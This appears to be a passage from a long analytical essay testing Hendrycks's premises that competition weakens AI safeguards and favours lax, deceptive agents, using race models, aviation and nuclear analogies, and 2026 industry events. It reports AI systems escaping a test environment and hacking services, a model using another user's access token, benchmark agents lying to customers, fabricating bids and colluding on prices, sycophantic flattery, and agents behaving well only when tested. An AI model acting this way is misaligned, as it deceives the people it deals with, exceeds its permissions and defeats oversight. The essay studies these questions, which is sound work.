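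The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They begin with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. All choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

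s = μ / (e × n)

or total safety if μ is at least e × n. With five teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take the greatest risks, because they have little chance of winning safely. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and on the enmity between teams, e. The second team can catch up only by choosing a safety level Δ below the leader's. This isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety level is Δ/e or lower, so the leader chooses Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is at its maximum (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

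The following table applies their formulas to races with μ = 2, averaging over the capabilities that the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Disaster if no capabilities are known | Disaster if each team knows its own | Disaster if every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams cut their precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

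The effect of information surprised Armstrong and his co-authors more. The race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because they then can't tell that they are weak or that a rival is close behind. This result concerns information about capability, so it doesn't justify all secrecy. Inspectors who let rivals verify one another's precautions might help them agree on a higher level of safety.

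No team in this model inherits anything from an earlier one, and none goes out of business before it chooses. The teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others, but they would be changing their policies, as in case B among the hundred agents. The model therefore gives P5 a better foundation than the analogy with evolution does. Its weakness is that it assumes precautions always slow a team down and that no customer, court or regulator punishes a team for skipping them. Many people would dispute that these assumptions hold in real markets.

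### Aviation and nuclear power

Airlines have competed for decades while flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich attribute this partly to better engineering and regulation and partly to passengers' concern for their own safety. An airline that neglects safety can lose its reputation and eventually its business, so if this is selection among firms, it works against carelessness. Their example is Pan Am, whose security failures came to light after terrorists bombed one of its flights over Lockerbie in 1988. The legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

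Hendrycks also admires the aviation industry's record, and reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent over twenty years. He wants governments to regulate AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, by approving designs before they enter service. So he doesn't think competition must always erode safety. But competition can still do damage in a regulated industry. Boeing hurried its 737 MAX to market to compete with Airbus, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide.

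Nuclear power is the other main counterexample. Early critics predicted that providers would compete to build cheap reactors quickly and let safety standards slip. Boudry and Friederich reply that nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even including accidents and waste. The estimated frequency of reactor core damage has also fallen over the decades.

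They add that some analysts think the rules have become excessive and have held back nuclear development. This gives Hendrycks some support, because making a technology safer can cause it to lose ground to dirtier sources of energy. But strict rules applied to all the reactor operators in a country, so careful operators did not have to compete against careless ones there. Caution may still have put reactors at a disadvantage against coal plants.

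Both industries show that safety can improve under competition, but they don't show that competition causes the improvement. A crash that kills passengers can also ruin the airline, so airlines have a strong reason to care about safety. The people harmed by an AI agent may have no contract with the firm that deployed it, so the firm may have less reason to protect them.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences. The first is the breadth of AI's uses. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, and regulators can write rules for each. AI could cause harm in very different ways, from helping someone make a biological weapon to seizing computing power for itself, and regulators may not identify them all in advance. The second is that engineers understand how a reactor works far better than they understand a deep learning model.

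Boudry and Friederich answer that neither difference gives a reason to expect *selfish* AI. This answers Hendrycks's conclusion well, but not P5, which concerns the safeguards that people put in place. If buyers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, a developer who spends more on safety can't easily charge more for it, so opacity removes one of the incentives that made airlines careful.

Learning from accidents may also work less well for AI than for aviation. Hendrycks recalls the saying that aviation rules "are written in blood", and he thinks AI rules must come before the disasters. The airline industry can write better rules after a crash that kills two hundred people because almost everyone else is still alive, which may not be true after an AI disaster.

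### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

Two leading developers weakened and strengthened their safeguards within the same year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and his co-authors predict: when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

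In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked companies and governments to coordinate on the speed of AI development. In a sequel on November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

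If the gap to the next company is three months, a six-week delay could use up almost half of it. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January.

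OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for models that OpenAI intended to deploy. After two weeks, OpenAI resumed some smaller runs but kept its largest planned run on hold (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, its main document on security (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

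In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reuters reported that month in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI had blocked internet access and fixed flaws in its defenses. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

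OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A company might accept these costs and delays to avoid lawsuits, new laws or another embarrassing breach, or because its staff believe the danger is serious. Whatever its motives, competition alone does not explain a developer's decision to stop training while its rivals continue.

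The same OpenAI post gives some support to the other half of P5. The company expects AI models to "soon drive most security work", including defense against other models. It also used teams of AI agents to test its restricted environments before resuming training. OpenAI was adding safeguards and handing decisions to AI at the same time, because it wanted defenses that could keep up with more capable models. A firm can therefore delegate more while strengthening its safeguards, although P5 presents delegation and weaker safeguards as parts of one trend. The danger is that people come to rely on models to find faults in other models, and may not be able to tell when the checking has failed.

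According to UA.News, Amodei argued that only a law, not voluntary restraint, could ensure that companies comply widely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles he proposed for such a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become. Companies that ask for a rule binding everyone are like the two leaders in the war example, who would both gain from a treaty but lose by holding back alone. The companies may also hope that a law will burden smaller competitors more than themselves.

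### Has a cautious company lost its place?

Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist delegating to AI "will simply be outcompeted". If he is right, there should be cautious companies that shrank or closed because of their caution while less careful ones took their business. There is no such case among the decisions of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened and loosened their policies, and neither replaced the other.

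The firms' reversals also count against a slower form of selection, which would need lasting differences in how much firms value safety. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in November it delayed its next model. If a company's policy can change that much in nine months, its competitors' growth over several years will show little about the policy it had at the start.

Anthropic's reputation for caution did not keep investors away either. The company listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News describes as the largest initial public offering in history. But investors bought the shares eleven days before Amodei published the essay about the delay, so the sale does not show how they would respond to the delay. It will take more than a few weeks to learn whether Anthropic loses customers because of it.

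P5 is therefore a good incentive argument if its conditions are stated. Competition will tend to weaken safeguards where cutting them saves time or money, where the harm falls on outsiders or stays hidden, and where no rule binds all competitors. It may strengthen safeguards where customers can see the danger or regulators can punish it. The argument that people will delegate decisions to AI is stronger, because they will want cheaper and more capable help even in an industry with little rivalry.

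Selection could still happen before companies become large, and the record of large companies wouldn't show it. Founders who refuse to race may never raise enough money to train a leading model, and so never appear on lists of AI developers. If that happens often, the industry will consist mostly of people willing to race, even if none of them ever weakens a safeguard. To find out, researchers would need to follow founders who sought money for AI companies, including those who failed, and compare how cautious they were when they started.

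## Do agents with fewer constraints do better?

A firm gains from loosening an agent's rules only if the agent then earns it more. Hendrycks's sixth premise (P6) is that agents with looser rules generally do earn more. An agent told only "don't get caught breaking the law" may rarely break it. But when it finds a profitable violation that nobody is likely to notice, it can go ahead, while an agent told not to break the law can't. Hendrycks also mentions an even looser rule, under which the agent accepts getting caught as long as the fines don't exceed the profits.

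### More options are never worse

Let S be the set of actions open to the strict agent and L the set open to the lax one. L contains everything in S and some illegal actions as well. If u(a) is the deployer's profit from action a, then

max u(a) over L ≥ max u(a) over S

because whatever the strict agent's best action is, the lax agent can take it too. The two sides are equal when no illegal action beats the best legal one. The mathematics therefore shows that the lax agent does at least as well, while Hendrycks writes that such agents "will generally outperform" strict ones. That stronger claim depends on how often breaking the law pays.

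The inequality holds even for one firm with one agent, so it doesn't depend on there being a population of agents. A manager who believes the inequality can loosen the agent's constraints immediately. Laxness is then a trait the manager wants, and P6 is an incentive argument whose truth depends on two assumptions.

One assumption is that the agent pursues the deployer's goal. Suppose a firm scores its sales agent by the number of sales. With a rule against discounts above 10 percent, the agent makes 100 sales at a profit of $5 each. Without the rule, it offers huge discounts and makes 300 sales at a loss of $1 each. The agent's score improves, but the firm goes from gaining $500 to losing $300. Even an agent with the right goal has to judge its options well. If it underestimates the chance of detection, it will break the law when it shouldn't, and the strict rule would have prevented the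 mistake.

The other assumption is that customers, suppliers and regulators treat the deployer the same way whichever rule its agent follows. In the formula, u(a) depends on what the agent does but not on what else it was free to do. People who deal with the agent may care a lot about those other options.

### When a fine makes the strict agent better

Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks, and in 5 of them it can gain an extra 2 by breaking a rule. Regulators detect each violation with probability 0.1 and impose a fine F. Customers pay 3 more in total for an agent that they know always obeys. On average, the lax agent gains 5 × (2 − 0.1F) from its violations, while the strict agent gains the 3 from customers. The deployer therefore prefers the lax agent when

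5 × (2 − 0.1F) > 3

which is true when F is below 14. With a fine of 10, the lax agent gains 5 and beats the strict one by 2. With a fine of 16, it gains only 2 and loses by 1.

At a fine of 16, each violation still earns 0.4 on average, so an agent that is free to break the rule will break it. The deployer would still prefer an agent that can't. Once the fine exceeds 20, a lax agent that calculates correctly stops breaking the rule, but customers may still refuse to pay it the extra 3 because they know it would start again if regulators grew careless.

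The gap between the two agents is also small compared with ordinary differences in skill. If each of the 100 tasks earns 1 in legal profit and the fine is 10, the lax agent brings in 105 and the strict agent 103. A strict agent that did the ordinary work 3 percent better would bring in 106.

Strictness may also lower an agent's payoff outside the five tempting tasks, which supports Hendrycks's argument. An agent that must never break the law may have to check every action, including the legal ones. If checking takes away 0.01 per task, or 1 in total, the fine has to reach 16 before the strict agent catches up.

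### Constraints that customers pay for

A constraint can help an agent because it changes what others are willing to do. Suppose a buying agent tells a supplier that a competitor has quoted a lower price. The supplier has a reason to cut its own price if it knows that the agent cannot lie about quotes, but it can ignore the message if it knows that the agent lies whenever lying is profitable. The honest agent may therefore get the better deal despite having fewer options.

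But this works only if the supplier can tell which kind of agent it has. If customers in the fine example cannot check, they will pay the same for both agents. The extra 3 then no longer favors the strict one, and a deployer who cares only about profit will choose the lax agent at any fine below 20. Customers who realize this will stop paying extra for promises of obedience. A partial check helps somewhat. If an inspection exposes a lax agent half the time, and customers then withhold the 3, the threshold falls to 17.

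A deployer can also pass an inspection and rewrite its agent's instructions the next day. Customers have more reason to trust a constraint that the developer trained into the model and the deployer can't remove. The developer might then be able to sell strictness as a feature, even to deployers who would sometimes like to avoid it.

Some customers want an agent to break rules for them, and the people harmed have no say in which agent runs. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over what it called an algorithmic pricing scheme that harms millions of renters. RealPage's customers are the landlords, who benefit from higher rents. In the fine example, if customers pay 3 more for an agent that breaks rules for them, the fine has to reach 26 before the deployer prefers a strict agent.

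### People who delegate with vague goals

The example of the fine assumes that deployers care only about money. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people behave when a machine can tell a profitable lie for them. In the basic task, a participant rolls a die in private ten times, reports each result and earns one cent per point reported. Honest reports earn about 35 cents on average, and ten reported sixes earn 60 cents.

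The game has no fine, so the options argument predicts that everyone who cares only about money will report sixes. In an experiment with 597 people, 95 percent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. The others had to delegate the reports to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75 percent were honest when they had to write down what the machine should report for each number, about 50 percent when they trained it by choosing one of three example datasets, and only about 15 percent when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In another experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages were nearly the same among those who did.

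Köbis and his co-authors think that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that the dial makes cheating more comfortable because nobody has to spell out the lie. Their explanation supports P6 in a way that the options argument doesn't. A manager who would never write "don't get caught breaking the law" may happily write "maximize profit" and end up with much the same agent. Their explanation also shows that deployers want more than money, so more of them would end up with honest agents if a form made them state the rule explicitly.

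The vagueness of the instructions seems to affect dishonesty more than whether the agent is a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that they asked machines for it more often than they asked human agents. In a second task, participants earned money and owed 35 percent of it in tax, which went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9 percent) than human agents (85.0 percent).

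The agents themselves differed much more. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to 975 people and to several language models. When told to cheat fully on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 percent. On the tax task, the models complied with about 60 percent of such requests. The human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40 percent across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money. All four models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The models that cheated were doing as their principals asked, and the principals kept the proceeds.

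A warning could reduce the cheating. The most effective one explicitly forbade misreporting and came at the end of the principal's instructions, while general reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective. A deployer who wants the cheating has no reason to add such a warning, so the developer or a regulator would have to require it.

These experiments show what people ask agents to do, but no agent gained copies or lost customers. A supplementary experiment came closest to selection: principals saw agents' past die-roll reports before choosing between them, and they preferred dishonest agents. They were also more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. But this was a single round of choosing a trait the principals wanted, with no vendor to build more of the chosen agents and no customers to object. In the die-roll and tax experiments with written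 instructions, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. If firms felt the same way, dishonest agents would find fewer buyers, but firms have far more tedious work to delegate than the ten die rolls participants faced.

### Running a vending machine for profit

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent a longer task with a vague goal. The agent has $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine business. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to exploit it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. According to its instructions, the company will judge it "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. In a competitive version called the arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

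Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it did this partly by lying to a customer about a refund, trying to coordinate prices with competitors, and deceiving suppliers about its purchase history. Opus 5 later reached $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says it fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. So far, this looks like good evidence for P6.

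*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the model fixed prices less often than its predecessors, showed none of their other deceptive or power-seeking behavior, and earned much less than Opus 4.7. But honesty explains few of the failures that Andon Labs lists. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, and often left its machine mostly empty. It also accepted wholesale prices about twice as high, which could partly reflect honesty, since a bluff can bring a price down. It did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Anthropic had also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several tests of agents, for example against malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

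Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Yet it finished behind Opus 4.8, which sometimes accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5, which never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude.

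The September results compare three models that deceived suppliers but did not collude. The figures in the table, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), are averages over six solo runs per model and four arena games.

| Model | Final balance, alone | Final balance, arena | Conduct toward suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
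| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Invented price histories and misstated agreed terms |

All three models deceived suppliers, yet one earned over $5,000 more than another when working alone. Differences in ability could easily hide the effect of deception on earnings. A cleaner test of P6 would be to run one model twice, with and without a firm rule against deceiving suppliers, and keep everything else the same.

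Vending-Bench also favors lax agents because scoring stops at the end of the year, so a price-fixing case that would reach court two years later doesn't affect the score. Some models also identified the setting as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real, so its conduct may not show how it would act in a real shop.

The benchmark shows that an instruction to maximize profit can be enough to make an agent deceive, but not whether a real owner would want it to. For an owner who checked only the bank balance, the deception would be a by-product she didn't see unless she read the agent's emails. The scores also don't show that deceptive agents spread. Buyers may order more copies of the agent that tops a leaderboard, but in these results they would get its deception along with its skill.

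According to Andon Labs, when Opus 4.8 declined to misbehave, it seemed to fear the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often cited ethics. In one run, Opus 4.8 rejected collusion as risky and probably against the rules, which is close to Hendrycks's "don't get caught". Andon Labs also speculates that Fable 5, which lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, chose what to refuse based on how easily others could detect it. If so, customers could not tell from a clean test record whether an agent obeys the law or only avoids getting caught, and they would have little reason to pay more for an agent with such a record.

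### Which constraints a deployer would remove

P6 holds if we take it to mean that deployers will prefer agents that break rules for them when the gain exceeds the expected penalties plus the lost business. Competition between firms can strengthen this preference, but a monopolist could have it too. Many deployers will probably act on it where fines are low, the victims are outsiders, and customers can't check what the agents do.

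By the same reasoning, deployers have no motive to remove the constraints that protect *them*, such as a rule against moving the firm's money into accounts that it doesn't control. An agent with its own aims might achieve them better without the rule, but then the inequality would hold for the agent's payoff, at the deployer's expense. P6 is therefore a reason to expect agents that are ruthless on their deployer's behalf, but not agents that serve themselves. Even Fable 5's plan to dictate a competitor's prices by making the competitor dependent on it for supplies would have given control of the competitor to the company that Fable 5 worked for.

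Hendrycks could reply that ruthlessness is hard to confine, because an agent that readily deceives suppliers might also deceive its owner. Agents that mislead their own users need separate treatment. There is some evidence that lax agents overstep their instructions. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to submit a code change without giving it the credentials it needed. It found another user's access token and used it without permission. An employer could well object to this and would then have a reason to tighten the agent's rules or buy a different one, though the model took the token to finish the job it had been given.

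## Deception and flattery

A firm that profits when its agent bluffs suppliers has no reason to want the agent to mislead the firm itself. Hendrycks's seventh premise (P7) is that agents that deceive their own users and operators will nevertheless spread, because people adopt them and the deception then helps them escape correction.

The premise contains three claims: that an agent can win adoption by only appearing useful, that training rewards an agent for saying what its raters believe, whether or not it is true, and that an agent can escape correction by behaving well only when someone is testing it. Good evidence supports the first two claims, but hidden information explains that evidence better than natural selection does. The third comes closer to a real evolutionary argument but has much less evidence.

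### A rater who is wrong on ten questions

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Hendrycks points out that this rewards truth only "according to what humans think is true". An AI that knows more than its rater can get a higher rating by telling the rater what he expects to hear, or by leaving out important but inconvenient facts. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

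Suppose a rater judges answers to 100 questions and has a false belief about 10 of them. A truthful agent wins his approval on 90 questions, and an agent that echoes his beliefs wins it on all 100. If half of the echoing agent's 10 false answers are later exposed, and it loses *k* approvals for each, its total falls to 100 − 5*k*. The truthful agent then has more approvals when *k* is greater than 2.

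More generally, let *w* be the number of questions the rater gets wrong and *q* the share of false answers that someone later exposes. The truthful agent earns 100 − w and the echoing agent earns 100 − qwk, so truthfulness wins when

q × k > 1

A better-informed rater makes fewer mistakes, which narrows the gap between the two agents but doesn't change which one is ahead. If he is wrong on only 2 questions and nobody exposes the false answers, the agent that echoes him still wins by 100 to 98. Only exposing false answers more often, or penalizing exposure more heavily, reverses the order. A programmer learns within minutes whether code runs, so *q* is high for code. It is lower for a question such as whether someone's poems are any good, because he may never find out.

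The echoing is a by-product that the rater doesn't see. He wants true answers but rewards false ones because he can't tell them apart, and he would withhold his approval if he could. The example doesn't need rival agents either, since a developer who trains a single model on these ratings still pushes it toward echoing. Hidden information causes the problem, and inheritance isn't needed to explain it.

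The ratings also don't show whether the agent is lying. An agent that had learned the same ten false beliefs from the same books, and sincerely held them, would also get 100 approvals. Hendrycks thinks evolution might favor the sincere agent, drawing on biologist Robert Trivers's idea that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. A tool that reads an AI's beliefs would not catch an AI that believed its own illusions. That is a fair warning about such tools, but a model can learn its teachers' errors without any evolution.

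Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply generation after generation. His expectation is too hopeful if people can't judge how well a system serves them, because they reward systems for how helpful they seem. In the example, a system seems more helpful than it is on 10 questions out of 100.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

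In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI refines its models by having them write responses, scoring the responses with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

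The model did well in OpenAI's own evaluations before the release. The small number of users who then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how two versions perform with real users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the model.

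OpenAI completed the release of the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Users shaped the model during training by rewarding responses that pleased them at that moment. OpenAI then chose the new model over the old one, largely because users liked it. Only OpenAI chose between whole models, and it had two candidates. The flattery was a by-product that the company had not seen when it made its choice, and it removed the trait soon after noticing it. Some users may simply have enjoyed the flattery.

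The episode therefore supports the claim that pleasing agents win adoption, but it counts against the claim that they escape correction, because OpenAI had kept the earlier version and could restore it. A slower change would have been harder to catch. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each had added a fifth of the flattery, every A/B test might have shown a slightly more popular model and nothing alarming. The small changes would have accumulated over several generations, as a Darwinian account requires, but they would have made the model more flattering, not more selfish.

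OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such problems even when A/B tests look good. In the rater example, this amounts to raising *q*, because the company now looks for a fault that users' approval had hidden.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests whether models become more deceptive when they learn from an audience's choices. In the sales task, a model reads an Amazon product description and writes two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each with a different persona, choose between the pitches. El and Zou then train the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discard the other. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the customers thought of both pitches.

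The election task uses candidates' biographies and simulated voters, and the social media task uses news articles and simulated readers. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,024 products, candidates or articles per task. They had GPT-4o check the messages against the source material. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version, in percentage points.

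| Task | Model | Gain in contests won | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One sales pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Llama's social media posts were the exception and became both more popular and more accurate. The paper's abstract pairs some gains with harms from different models or training methods, so comparisons within one row of the table are safer.

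The simulated customers selected the message they preferred. They had the same problem as the rater, since they saw only the messages and couldn't look up whether the claim about silicone was true.

The false claims can't have won many of these contests, however. After training, 2.6 percent of Llama's sales pitches contained one. If each of those pitches had had an even chance of winning without the false claim and had won because of it, Llama's score would have risen by only 1.3 points, but it rose by 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the false claims, the gain came mainly from something else, perhaps livelier writing, and the false claims were a by-product.

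False claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose by about 40 percent in relative terms, while sales hardly improved. Further training may therefore make this model less accurate even when the audience barely rewards the change. Researchers could test how much the audience's choices contribute to the rise in false claims by training another copy on pitches picked at random.

El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after text feedback. The participants preferred the later version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. This is good evidence that training on simulated customers produces pitches that work on real ones. Very few of the pitches were false, though, so the result is poor evidence that people prefer false ones.

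The experiment has variation, a choice between variants, and some retention, since the winning pitches shape the trained model. But each model went through its training data only once, and no model gained copies or displaced another. The results don't show whether falsehoods would keep increasing over ten rounds or level off after two. A seller who found the silicone claim might remove it, since US law forbids deceptive sales practices, or keep it for the extra sales. If sellers generally kept such claims, falsehood would be a trait they wanted or at least tolerated, and the weak penalties that El and Zou emphasize would explain why.

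### Do people prefer flattering models?

If people knowingly prefer flattery, developers have a reason to supply it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

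*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a smaller but consistent effect on ratings. People judged sycophantic responses to be about 9 percent higher in quality, both when they imagined a situation and when they talked with the AI themselves. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, give a reason to doubt that more flattery always wins more approval. They tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the mildly sycophantic version to criticize only gently, and the strongly sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of the facts. The baseline had no special instructions. Under repeated challenges from a simulated user, the objective version was accurate 81.9 percent of the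 time, the baseline 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

Naveed and Fain then assigned people at random to one version. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 got feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. The quality of their final emails didn't differ significantly either.

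Each study had about fifty people per version, so a modest preference for flattery could have gone undetected. People may also notice flattery more when they can compare several AIs, as the 500 people in the other experiment did. If the result holds, though, approval pushes models away from blunt correction but not toward limitless flattery. An evolutionary forecast that extends the trend indefinitely would then be wrong, because further flattery gives a model no advantage once it is agreeable enough.

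The objective version was instructed to point out problems and stand its ground, so it differed in manner as well as accuracy, and people may have disliked the manner. A model that corrected them just as often but more tactfully might have scored better, and developers who found such a model would have less reason to give up accuracy.

In all these experiments, users chose or rated based on how the conversation felt. It is less clear whether they wanted flattery or failed to recognize it. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expect from AI. They also cite experiments in which sycophantic AI made people more certain of their political views and less willing to repair relationships after a conflict. Researchers could show people each model's accuracy and its effects on earlier users, then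 let them choose again. People who switched would have gotten the flattery as a by-product they hadn't noticed, while people who stayed would want it or accept it.

A developer can respond to either result by changing the reward signals, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs-up ratings, without waiting for less flattering rivals to fail. So even a market with one developer could end up with a flattering model, and a market with fifty developers could end up with honest models if customers discovered the flattery and objected.

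### Behaving well only when tested

Volkswagen fitted cars with software that changed how the engine ran during emissions tests. The cars passed, then polluted more on the road. Hendrycks compares these cars to an AI agent that learns to recognize tests, behaves well during them, and acts selfishly after its release.

Volkswagen, however, installed its emissions-cheating software to get past a regulator. An AI developer could cheat a safety inspector in the same way, and its wish to sell the model would explain why. But in Hendrycks's scenario, the agent deceives its own developer, which would object if it knew.

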